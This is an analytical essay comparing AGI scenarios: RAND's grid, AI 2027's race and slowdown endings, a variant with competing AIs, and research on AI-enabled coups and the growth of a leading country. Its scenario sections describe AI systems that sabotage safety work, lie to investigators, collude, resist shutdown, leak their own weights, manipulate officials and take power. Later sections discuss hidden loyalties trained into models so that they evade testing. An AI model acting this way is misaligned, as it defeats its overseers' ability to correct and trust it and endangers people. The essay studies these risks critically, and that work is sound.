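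In the good version of decentralisation, democracies share AGI among themselves and keep its inputs from everyone else. The scenario therefore supports wide use within an alliance that controls the technology, but gives much less support to publishing the strongest models for anyone to download.

### The New '90s

In The New '90s, American companies build AGI in close partnership with their government. AI proves much better at finding software flaws than at fixing them, so the government decides to control AI development directly. Other countries build AGI more than a year later and take years longer to put it to use. By then, American systems have sped up research in biology, materials and manufacturing, which strengthens the country's economy and armed forces. The United States decides who gets access to the best AGI and how to distribute its benefits.

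The main difference from the coalition scenario is that attack has the advantage. Pavel and colleagues also assume that the United States relies far less on other countries than it does now. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their study, where they explain that the United States doesn't control the chip supply chain and that Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced chips. If Taiwan stopped supplying them before American factories could replace it, the lead might not last.

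A year's lead may not be enough anyway. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND study, models two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and hardware. Better AI attracts more use, and more use yields experience that improves the AI, so the first two gaps can widen each other. But imitation tends to close the quality gap, and the gap in use narrows as the follower adopts AI too.

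In the simplest version of the model, the leader pulls away if the product of the two feedback rates exceeds the product of the rates at which the gaps would otherwise close. Suppose the quality gap closes at a rate of 0.3 a year and the gap in use at 0.2, which gives a product of 0.06. If each gap feeds the other at a rate of 0.2, the product of the feedback rates is 0.04, and the lead fades. If that rate is 0.3, the product is 0.09, and even a small lead keeps growing.

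Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different values and found that leads could grow or shrink. A leader could also stay ahead by spending its extra income on hardware, and a chip shortage would then protect its position. The follower had a much better chance of preventing a lasting lead if it acted while the gap was small. But nobody has measured the feedback rates for AGI, so Sytsma let them take any value from 0 to 1. The model also leaves out misuse and loss of control. It can show how a lead might become permanent, but not how likely that is.

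A lasting technical lead does not automatically give a country power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that a country with AGI would need to find valuable tasks for it and do them at a reasonable cost compared with the alternatives. An AGI that could design an excellent warship would not shorten the years it takes to train the crew or expand the shipyard unless it could also help with those tasks.

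China would also have to accept its decline, which it refuses to do in Mushroom Cloud Computing. Pavel and colleagues compare its position with that of Japan in 1941, which attacked Pearl Harbor rather than let American sanctions strangle its economy. They note that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy, which might restrain it. Still, The New '90s and Mushroom Cloud Computing could begin the same way, with a growing American lead and tight controls on chips, and which one follows might depend on what China's leaders decide.

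Pavel and colleagues say little about what would restrain the American government. They assume that AGI strengthens the state's legitimacy, or at least doesn't weaken it, and that officials and companies find a good way to govern the technology. But a government with direct control of AGI would gain power over its own citizens as well as foreign rivals. Bullock and colleagues would count that as a step towards the despotic edge of the corridor, regardless of how it affected the country's position abroad.

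### Authoritarian Advantage

In Authoritarian Advantage, China gains the lead because AGI suits its form of government. The state uses automated surveillance to find and repress dissidents with almost perfect accuracy, and robots replace low-skilled workers. China gains influence over countries in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering them surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared computing power. Disinformation, unemployment and unrest preoccupy the United States, and its attempts to protect its industries from Chinese competition slow its economy and strain its alliances.

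The essential assumption is that AGI helps authoritarian governments more than democratic ones. Pavel and colleagues give several reasons why it might. AGI could process enough information to make central planning work. An AI adviser, which would be "inherently loyal and presumably truthful", could also solve the "dictator's dilemma", in which subordinates tell a ruler what he wants to hear. Democracies might adopt AGI more slowly because of privacy laws and public consultation.

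The argument about the adviser is weak. A regime that trains its AI to respect censorship may get a model that also avoids awkward subjects with the ruler. The model would also depend on reports from local officials, who would still have reasons to falsify them. Surveillance could catch some of the lies, but only if the regime watched its officials as closely as it watched dissidents.

During the Cold War, some Western thinkers feared that Soviet economic planning might prove superior. Pavel and colleagues cite *The Year 2000*, the book in which Kahn and Wiener explained the scenario method, as an example. Pavel and colleagues accept that events had refuted the fear by 1991, but suggest that AGI could remove the weaknesses that made planning fail.

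China's advantage in this scenario comes from using AI widely, a strategy it pursues in reality. Experts the RAND team consulted in 2023 thought China was unlikely to make the next major breakthrough but might integrate existing technology better. Panellists in a report by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) likewise contrasted American firms' interest in breakthroughs with China's "AI Plus" strategy of spreading AI through existing industries. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's.

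This evidence makes the scenario more plausible but also suggests that it is in the wrong row. China could gain influence in this way even if several countries had equally good AGI, or if the United States had built it first. A government that watched only the race to develop AGI might miss this. The scenario would fail if democracies cushioned the effects of automation on workers, if other countries found suppliers they preferred, or if AGI proved as useful to citizens and the press as to the police.

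### The AGI Coup

In The AGI Coup, a coalition of AI systems becomes the strongest power in the world, above any human group. A few rich companies race to build AGI and use it to speed up their own research, which soon produces systems far more capable than people. Armed forces come to depend on the systems too, and anyone more cautious falls behind. The companies have been hasty, and their safeguards don't stop the systems from pursuing their own goals. The systems coordinate and take on so much essential work that people can't switch them off, even after noticing them misbehave.

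Four things have to go wrong, the first being that AI systems acquire goals that conflict with human interests. Pavel and colleagues cite experiments in which systems trained by trial and error learned unintended goals, and theoretical work suggesting that many kinds of autonomous agent would seek power.

Next, the people and tools meant to catch the problem have to fail. People tend to defer to automated systems, especially when they have to decide quickly or can't easily check the answer. Some companies plan to have AI systems help design and supervise their more advanced successors. That could make each generation more reliable, but an undetected flaw could also pass to the next generation and get worse.

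The systems must then collude. Pavel and colleagues cite early research suggesting that language models could do this, but their scenario assumes collusion on a much larger scale. Systems from competing companies might have incompatible goals, and one could then gain by exposing another's plans. But they could cooperate as long as people were an obstacle to all of them.

Finally, the systems have to be strong enough to overcome governments. Pavel and colleagues don't try to explain how, because they think past coups are a poor guide to what AGI could do, and this makes the last step hard to test. They also describe a route that needs no collusion, in which people hand over one function after another because AGI is more efficient, until systems with the wrong goals run much of society. A government could make this less likely by keeping enough trained staff to run essential services without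 AI, though it would pay for them every year and might never need them.

Each company in this scenario cuts corners because it fears its competitors. The same problem occurs on a larger scale in the Wild Frontier, where careless developers also release systems that behave dangerously. Loss of control is therefore possible in either row of the grid. Having a single careful developer might carry the least risk of this, but that developer would be in a position to dominate everyone else.

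### What a planner can do with the grid

Pavel and colleagues chose extreme outcomes over likely ones. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable", and argue that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparation. That is a good reason to study such scenarios, but it doesn't help a government decide which disaster to guard against when a measure against one makes another more likely.

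Suppose a restriction on AI would halve the chance of the diffuse outcome and double the chance of the concentrated one, and that both outcomes would be equally bad. If the chances were 10 per cent for the diffuse outcome and 2 per cent for the concentrated one, the restriction would reduce the total risk from 12 to 9 per cent. If they were 2 per cent for the diffuse outcome and 10 per cent for the concentrated one, it would raise the total from 12 to 21 per cent. The right policy therefore depends on probabilities that the study doesn't give. Even rough ranges from the 26 interviews would have been useful, though most of the interviewees were AI experts. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios may reflect the interviewees' blind spots.

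The grid also makes the outcomes look more separate than they are, because its axes affect each other, as Pavel and colleagues point out. If training becomes cheap, no country can easily dominate, so the conditions for The Wild Frontier almost rule out The New '90s. Politics can also change the number of developers. For example, fear of a rival can lead to export controls that leave fewer companies able to compete.

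The American viewpoint affects the study's conclusions most. Pavel and colleagues call investment in US leadership a foundational strategy "across multiple favorable scenarios". But assumption-based planning looks for the places where a plan could fail, which is the opposite of testing a policy against scenarios in which things go well. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, a growing American lead frightens China into considering war.

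Other RAND researchers have since proposed less competitive strategies. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should put avoiding disaster first, whatever course AGI takes, and keep its options open. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses game theory to argue that shared dangers, including the spread of AGI, could give rivals a reason to cooperate. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI uses crisis games to explore whether real officials would see it that way.

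A planner who doesn't know how likely each future is can at least start by improving defences, for example by repairing software flaws faster. This would protect people from the attackers in The Wild Frontier and weaken the American government's reason for taking control of AI in The New '90s.

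## AI 2027 and its alternative with several competing AI systems

The RAND team described eight possible outcomes but said little about the order of events leading to them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), published a few months earlier, in April 2025, describes a single path in steps of about a month. It follows a fictional American company from its first useful coding agents to superintelligence, with two possible endings. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

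Unlike many scenario writers, who deny that they are predicting anything, Kokotajlo and colleagues say their goal in AI 2027 is predictive accuracy. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, although their median estimates were somewhat later. Power ends up concentrated in both of the scenario's endings, including the one they wrote to be hopeful.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

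The company, OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors. It concentrates on AI that can do AI research, because each improvement helps produce the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this speedup with a progress multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | What it can do | Multiplier |
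|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes well under close supervision | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Outperforms the best human programmers | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | Does most of the research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Outperforms every human AI researcher | 50 |

The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which Kokotajlo and colleagues think account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes total progress only about five times as fast as normal.

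In March, OpenBrain automates coding with 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed, but the multiplier only reaches 4. Someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running, and the experiments take time on a limited number of chips. To improve these decisions, OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to produce practice research projects and trains its systems on them. Agent-4 eventually chooses experiments better than any person, but the shortage of chips remains.

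In the ending where nobody slows down, a successor called Agent-5 is much better than the best human at every cognitive task by December 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that their forecast is less certain after 2026, because it no longer extrapolates existing trends. They think progress during 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster than they describe. At a fifth of the speed, the nine months between the superhuman programmer and superintelligence would become almost four years, which would give competitors and governments far more time to react.

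### Why the lead grows

In most industries, followers catch up because copying is cheaper than inventing. In Sytsma's model of competing economies, a lead lasts only if the feedback that widens it is stronger than imitation. In *AI 2027*, this feedback grows stronger and imitation gets harder.

By August 2027, OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 and that of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is 10. Each month OpenBrain makes 25 months of ordinary algorithmic progress and DeepCent makes 10, so the gap grows by 15 months of progress. The gap in calendar time hardly changes, going from two months in August to three in November if OpenBrain keeps racing. But each month of the lead represents more progress as research speeds up. A two-month lead equals four months of ordinary research at a steady multiplier of 2, and a hundred months, or more than eight years, at a multiplier of 50.

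That calculation assumes there is always more to discover. A company that does eight years of research in two months also runs out of easy discoveries sooner, and a follower can then catch up. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept this, and expect Agent-4's design to reach its limits soon. In their scenario, OpenBrain keeps its lead because Agent-4 finds a new design in time. If Agent-4 took much longer, DeepCent could catch up.

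DeepCent's best chance to copy OpenBrain comes in February 2027, when Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it. OpenBrain then restricts the connections to its data centres, and by August the government has caught the last spy by wiretapping employees. OpenBrain also keeps its best systems for its own use. In July its American competitors are only approaching the capabilities it had in January. When they ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, the President takes OpenBrain's side.

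Even with the stolen system, DeepCent works at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. China has 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, while OpenBrain alone has 20 per cent and all American companies together have 70 per cent. A brilliant team could make up for a shortage of chips when people did the research, but once AI does it, a company with more chips can run more researchers as well as more experiments. This is the best reason to think that automated research widens a lead, but the advantage goes to whoever has the most chips, which may not be the company that automated first. OpenBrain's American competitors together have more computing power than OpenBrain, and could overtake it if they pooled enough of theirs.

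AI 2027 pays less attention to disorder caused by many actors. In July 2027 OpenBrain releases a cheaper system, Agent-3-mini, and a tester finds that, with some extra training, the system can guide amateurs through designing a biological weapon. The government thinks terrorists might well destroy civilisation if they obtained the weights. They don't, and the version on OpenBrain's servers resists attempts to misuse it. But in early 2026 an open-weight model had matched the system OpenBrain was selling a few months before. If open-weight models had kept up that pace, one as dangerous as Agent-3-mini might have appeared by early 2028.

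### Who holds power in the two endings

In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work and is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers tried to give it. A whistleblower tells the press, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two changed votes would reverse the outcome.

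In the race ending, OpenBrain makes superficial fixes and carries on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 becomes an adviser to most senior officials and makes sure the committee sees only evidence in its favour. By mid-2028, people still hold every office but approve almost everything Agent-5 recommends. A Chinese system is in much the same position in Beijing. The two systems talk their governments into an arms race and then into a peace treaty, under which both countries replace their AI with Consensus-1, a successor that the two systems design together and that secretly serves them. In 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

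This scenario is close to RAND's AGI Coup, but AI 2027 includes a step that Pavel and colleagues left out. Governments come to depend on the AI long before it turns on them, so it doesn't have to defeat any of them.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts. Investigators question the copies separately, catch them in contradictory lies, and persuade the company to shut the system down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 makes AI research only 20 times as fast, whereas Agent-4 had reached 70 times, and DeepCent catches up.

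The President then uses the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over private industry, to close the AGI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 per cent, five times China's share. By February 2028 it is ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150. Automated research widens the lead this time too, but only after the government takes chips from OpenBrain's competitors.

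The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. At most twenty people therefore control the world's strongest AI, and a few of them fantasise about taking it for themselves. This is difficult because every member can read the others' conversations with the AI, changes to its instructions need the whole committee's approval, and the committee's formal orders override those of any one member. Giving the AI a secret loyalty is also harder while people can read its reasoning.

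These rules protect the members from each other but do little to protect anyone else. The committee discusses whether it needs safeguards against its own desire for power, but mostly avoids the question. In an election year, OpenBrain releases a superhuman AI with undisclosed instructions to improve public opinion of AI. The Vice President's opponent wants Congress to control the technology. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, and he wins the election.

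The committee gives both parties equal help from the AI, partly because it fears whistleblowers and a backlash from Congress, the courts and the public. That fear seems unlikely to last. Within a year or so, AI and robots are on the way to doing almost all the work and the government runs a superintelligent surveillance system, so the committee needs other people's cooperation less and less. By the early 2030s, most countries have joined a world government under obvious American control.

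Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this ending as the most likely way for people to stay in control after the discovery about Agent-4, not as a recommendation. They compare the committee to the "Conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, who can shape all later generations as they please. In this story, solving alignment keeps the AI under human control but doesn't determine which people control it.

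### Several competing AI systems

By early 2026, no American company had as large a lead as the fictional OpenBrain has in *AI 2027*. That January, the AI Futures Project published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which Steven Veld changes two of *AI 2027*'s main assumptions. OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists attempts to shut it down. Veld keeps the original dates because changing too much at once would make it hard to see what caused the differences.

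He also makes several smaller changes: alignment is slightly easier, the US government is more competent, and AI is more persuasive. The first two make a good ending more likely however many companies there are, so readers can't tell from the story how much of the difference comes from competition.

Competition pushes the three companies to release their systems early. One of NeuroMorph's systems removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. Public anger leads to stricter oversight before the most dangerous systems arrive. NeuroMorph spends more on safety, and Elaris uses its research to build Elara-3, which turns out to be aligned.

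Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its plans, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and allies with DeepCent's AI, later called Deep-2. The US government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other, decides that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. Agent-4 then publishes its weights across the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American domination.

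The United States offers other countries a share of its computing power if they let inspectors check that they aren't running Agent-4. More than a dozen refuse, including Russia, India, Brazil and Iran. Agent-4 also helps hackers, terrorists and organised criminals, partly so that frightened governments will hire it to fight crime. Agent-4 refuses or quietly sabotages any task that doesn't suit it, so the criminals serve its plans as much as their own, even though this looks like the diffuse outcome.

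After an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data centre, the three AI systems negotiate. Deep-2 gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 keeps the last quarter for the United States and its allies. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose a war, but they get three-quarters because they are more willing to risk one than Elara-3, which wants to avoid the deaths. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the American AI has a stronger position, bargains harder and gets most of space.

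| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Competing AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading US developers** | One | One, which absorbs its competitors | Three, which become one |
| **Who has real control** | Misaligned AI | A committee of ten to twenty people | The US government with Elara-3, alongside two misaligned AIs |
| **Other governments** | Powerless | Join an American-led order | Some gain influence through Agent-4, then join an American-led order |
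| **Final enforcer** | Consensus-1 | Consensus-1 | Consensus-1 |

Competition between the American companies lasts less than a year. Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph in October, and in November the President has most of OpenBrain's computing power sold to Elaris. A new Oversight Committee takes charge, though close allies get votes on some major decisions. Power is spread more widely than in either original ending, but two AI systems that do not care about people now hold much of it.

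To enforce their agreement, the AI systems design another Consensus-1. Until enough chips can run it, the world shuts down about 90 per cent of its AI computing power and puts up with stifling surveillance. The result is close to Bostrom's singleton, but created by negotiation instead of conquest. Veld was surprised that his story ended so much like the slowdown ending. He tried other endings and ran into problems, but he had borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* and couldn't tell whether the similarity reflected reality or his lack of imagination. The three stories come from one group and share a plot device, so they are weak evidence that competition ends this way.

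His more useful argument is that having more developers makes it more likely that at least one builds an aligned system, but also that at least one builds a misaligned one. If each company has an independent 30 per cent chance of building an aligned system, and otherwise builds a misaligned one, then a single company has a 70 per cent chance of building a misaligned system. With three companies, the chance of at least one aligned system rises to about 66 per cent, and the chance of at least one misaligned system rises to about 97 per cent.

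A world with several developers will therefore probably have both aligned and misaligned systems, and the outcome depends heavily on which kind has the advantage. Veld thinks an aligned system benefits from telling the truth and from human support. A misaligned system can break laws and act without permission, and it gains most wherever attack is easier than defence.

### The objection to detailed stories

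The main objection to such a detailed story is that each added step makes the whole less likely. If ten steps each have an 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11 per cent. Each step would need a probability of about 93 per cent for the whole story to have an even chance.

Extra detail nevertheless tends to make a story more convincing, because each event seems to explain the next. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In one of their experiments, a group of professional forecasters estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a subsequent break in relations between the Soviet Union and the United States. Another group estimated the probability of a break in relations for any reason, and gave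 a lower figure.

Readers are more likely to mistake vividness for probability in *AI 2027* than in most scenarios. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote it in an engaging style. A committee voting 6–4 is also easier to picture than an unspecified decision by unspecified overseers, even though it is less likely.

But the objection applies only to the exact sequence of events, and other sequences could lead to the same outcome. If China failed to steal Agent-2, the story would be wrong, but OpenBrain's lead would be even larger. For one company and its government to dominate, perhaps only three things have to happen: automated research speeds up progress enormously, competitors can't copy the results in time, and the government backs the leader instead of restraining it. With an illustrative probability of 80 per cent for each, the chance of all three is about 51 per cent. To show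 that the concentrated outcome is unlikely, a critic has to argue against one of these three assumptions rather than just count the events in the story.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted that vague claims are more likely to be true than detailed ones, but said that specific hypotheses are worth working through even when each one is improbable. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that writing out the whole picture makes them notice questions they would have missed, and that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right. They compare the exercise to the US military's war games about Taiwan.

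Veld's story supports the point about noticing questions. Kokotajlo has conceded that Agent-4's meek acceptance of its shutdown was a flaw in the slowdown ending. A paper that said only "the company regains control" would have hidden this flaw. Kokotajlo found the upheaval and grand treaty in Veld's version a bit too fast and optimistic, but noted that similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

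Kokotajlo and colleagues also point to a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, which correctly anticipated American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing 100 million dollars but got much else wrong. That record is a reason to take him seriously, but people remember the forecaster whose story came true and forget the others. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they aim for predictive accuracy in AI 2027, so they have little reason to object if readers treat its story as likely.

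### How the predictions have fared

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). They found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The 65 per cent figure is an average by category. They preferred this to averaging the fifteen individual predictions, which gives 75 per cent, because seven of those are about computing power.

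| Prediction for 2025 | Result | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 85 per cent on a software-engineering test, SWE-bench Verified, by mid-2025 | 74.5 per cent | Speed |
| Length of coding task that AI can complete | Between 0.66 and 1.04 times the predicted pace, depending on the version of the forecast | Speed |
| 18 billion dollars in annualised revenue for the leading company | About 20 billion | Speed |
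| A valuation of 500 billion dollars by June | Reached by October | Speed |
| How much AI accelerates AI research | Behind | Speed and concentration |
| A lead of three to nine months over other companies | Zero to two months between the top American companies | Concentration |

Revenue and test scores show how fast the industry is moving, but not whether one company is pulling ahead. In a later reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction since February. That makes AI look more valuable but doesn't make the concentrated outcome more likely.

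The narrow lead counts against the idea that one company would get far ahead on its own. Companies with similar systems and numbers of chips would have similar multipliers, so the gap between them needn't grow, and a single setback could change the order. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses its whole lead by stopping to rebuild its AI. But even a short lead could matter if research became fast enough. With a multiplier of 50, a two-week lead would equal about two years of ordinary progress. Even in a close race, a government could also merge the companies, as happens in Veld's story.

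The acceleration of research matters for both speed and concentration because it widens the lead. Lifland and Kokotajlo marked this prediction down mainly because their starting estimate had been too high. After *AI 2027* came out, the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools from early 2025. The forecasters now think that the acceleration at the end of 2025 was about what they had estimated for early 2025, which puts it most of a year behind their prediction. The evidence is thin, however. Anthropic's technical staff reported a median doubling of their coding speed, but that was their own estimate, and faster coding speeds up research much less when experiments have to wait for chips.

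At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before, which moves this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A slower rise would give competitors more time to copy the leader and legislatures more time to decide who should give the AI its orders, but a later start wouldn't by itself change who ends up in control.

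All these results are for 2025, when automated research has barely begun to matter in the story. The scenario has one company pulling away in 2027, and the graders doubted that even the evidence from 2026 would show whether this was about to happen.

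## How a small group or one country could take control with AI

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the AI obeys its owners, and a committee of at most twenty people still ends up controlling the world. The committee forms unplanned during an emergency, but other researchers have studied how people could take such control deliberately. A small group could use AI to seize a state, or the country with the best AI could outgrow all the others until the other economies hardly mattered. Both routes assume that the AI stays obedient, unlike the systems in RAND's "The AGI Coup", which take power for themselves. Much of the work on these two routes comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI.

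### Why coups have needed many people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the observation that even dictators depend on soldiers to use force and civil servants to carry out decisions. When Wolfgang Kapp's supporters occupied Berlin in March 1920, many civil servants refused to work for him, a general strike shut the city down, and he fled within days.

The same dependence can bring down an elected government even as its support among voters grows. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the example of Chile, where President Salvador Allende's coalition raised its share of the vote from 36 per cent in 1970 to 44 per cent in March 1973. Six months later the armed forces turned on him and seized power, ending 46 years of democracy.

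*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, an opinion post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that very small forces have carried out successful coups when their timing was good and nobody else blocked their way. But such a coup depends on a great many armed people standing aside, and the plotters can't be sure beforehand that they will. Recruiting more of them helps, but it makes a leak more likely. If each conspirator has an independent 1 per cent chance of giving the plot away, five conspirators have a 95 per cent chance of keeping it secret, while 300 have a 5 per cent chance.

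Davidson and colleagues consider how AI that surpasses top human experts in skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack could enable a coup. They think this could happen even in an established democracy, and that the most likely plotters are leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They identify three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to particular leaders, hidden loyalties in AI systems, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

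### AI workforces loyal to particular leaders

If AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials and answer to one person, nobody is left who could stop that person by refusing to obey. Workers would also lose the leverage that helped them win reforms such as public education. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that elites would then have a reason to undo those reforms. A ruler who took power with AI could therefore be harder to remove than one who took it with an army of conscripts.

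However, an army can't replace its soldiers until factories have built the robots, which would take years and a great deal of public money. That would give legislators time to ask whom the robots obey. Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be cautious, but worry that competition with foreign rivals will rush them.

Government offices could change much faster because officials can be replaced with software alone. An official might refuse to draw up a list of the president's critics, but an AI system that complied would remove that obstacle, even if every soldier were still human. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a podcast interview recorded in December 2025 that gradual shifts like this may be as dangerous as deliberate coups. They are harder to resist because no single step looks like a seizure of power.

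Automation could also make coups harder. Plotters can bribe or frighten a soldier, but an AI built to obey the law might refuse unlawful orders in every unit at once. The danger comes from whose orders the system puts first. In a constitutional crisis, both sides usually claim that the law supports them, so the designers would have to decide in advance whether the system should follow the president, the legislature or a court.

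### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could also appear to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. Human spies have to be recruited and placed one at a time, but copies of one compromised model could work throughout a ministry. If AI systems help to train their successors, they could pass on this secret loyalty without any person knowing.

Building a secret loyalty into an AI model would be difficult. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending models against tampering, rates secret loyalties as harder to carry out than simple sabotage. The hidden goal has to survive later training, and colleagues may notice odd training data. But the paper rates insider threats as moderately likely, because insiders know the systems and the gaps in the monitoring. It also warns that if AI capabilities suddenly jumped, executives could face "unprecedented temptation or pressure" to make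 models loyal to themselves. If an executive's research staff consisted mostly of AI systems, there would be few human colleagues to notice the tampering.

Testing is a weak defence against this because a test reveals only the behaviour it triggers. *AI Integrity* describes a military drone that works normally during trials but fails to engage any target that carries the enemy's markers. A tester who doesn't know about the markers could run thousands of trials without finding the fault.

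Some cases fall between a hidden loyalty and an ordinary company policy. The fictional company OpenBrain gives its public AI undisclosed instructions to improve people's opinion of AI, which is far short of a coup but works in the same way. Requiring developers to publish their models' instructions would expose such a policy, but not a loyalty that someone had trained into the model.

### Exclusive access and internal deployment

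The third risk factor is that a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else. Someone plotting to take power gains less from an AI that is brilliant at strategy if the courts, the army and the press have one too.

The gap could open without outsiders noticing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines internal deployment, in which a developer makes a system available only within its own organisation. Stix and colleagues expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, mainly for AI research, and some systems may never be released to the public. A company has a commercial reason to keep such a system to itself, because customers can learn something about how it works by using it.

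Stix and colleagues say that power gained in this way could be both undetected and unconstrained. Outsiders might not detect it because they watch for new data centres and large purchases of chips, and a company that improved its AI mainly through better software would need neither. In their example of how fast this could happen, algorithms currently become three times as efficient each year, and internal AI raises that to nine times. The company would then make a year's ordinary progress in six months. This doubles the rate of progress, although they describe it as tripling. Tripling the rate would make algorithms 27 times as efficient each year and compress a year's progress into four months.

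The power could be unconstrained because regulators work slowly and an AI workforce doesn't strike. In one hypothetical case, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next system and gradually start using it for their own ends. Corporate wrongdoing normally needs employees' help and leaves a paper trail, but this kind of misuse would need much less help. Stix and colleagues also describe a scenario that requires no bad intentions, in which a government comes to rely on a company's AI for its most important work and political power gradually shifts to whoever controls the AI.

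*AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026), a research note on what the first AGI project might become, argues that a private company is less likely than a government to end up ruling the world. The government starts with far more physical force, can monitor the company, and can take it over once the danger is clear. This is a strong objection to the idea of a company coup only if officials know what the company has, which depends on solving the problem that Stix and colleagues describe. The objection also doesn't apply to a head of state, who already commands the police.

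Competitors are another check. If the top American companies' AI systems were as close in capability as they were at the end of 2025, anyone plotting to take control with one company's AI would face rivals with AI nearly as capable.

Plotters could hack into automated weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a successful cyberattack on such a force would give its power to the attacker as well as disabling it. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which finds and exploits software flaws by itself, brings this closer. But the argument applies only once armed forces have widely deployed fully autonomous weapons, and AI has gained the hacking skill well before that point. A developer that gives such a model only to a few trusted users, to keep it from criminals, creates the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

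All three risk factors rest on the assumption that the AI would do what the plotters want, which a LessWrong comment on *AI-enabled coups* disputes. Plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and they couldn't easily use other people to check on it, because the plan depends on involving as few people as possible. A misaligned system would then have an excellent opportunity to keep the power for itself. That risk might deter a rational plotter, but an overconfident one could go ahead and bring about the coup RAND describes, in which the AI takes power.

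### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might dominate the others without a coup or a war. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Forethought asks whether the country leading in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing faster, without breaking any international norm. It describes its answers as speculative.

Suppose a country produces 25 per cent of world output and grows by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. Its share would reach 90 per cent in about 14 years. The ratio of its output to the rest of the world's would have to rise 27-fold, from 1:3 to 9:1, and it would rise by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. By the end, the other countries' output would have grown by about half, while the leader's would be nearly 40 times its original size.

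| Years | Leader's share if others grow 3% a year | Leader's share if others grow 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 52% | 33% |
| 10 | 77% | 43% |
| 14 | 90% | 51% |
| 20 | 97% | 62% |

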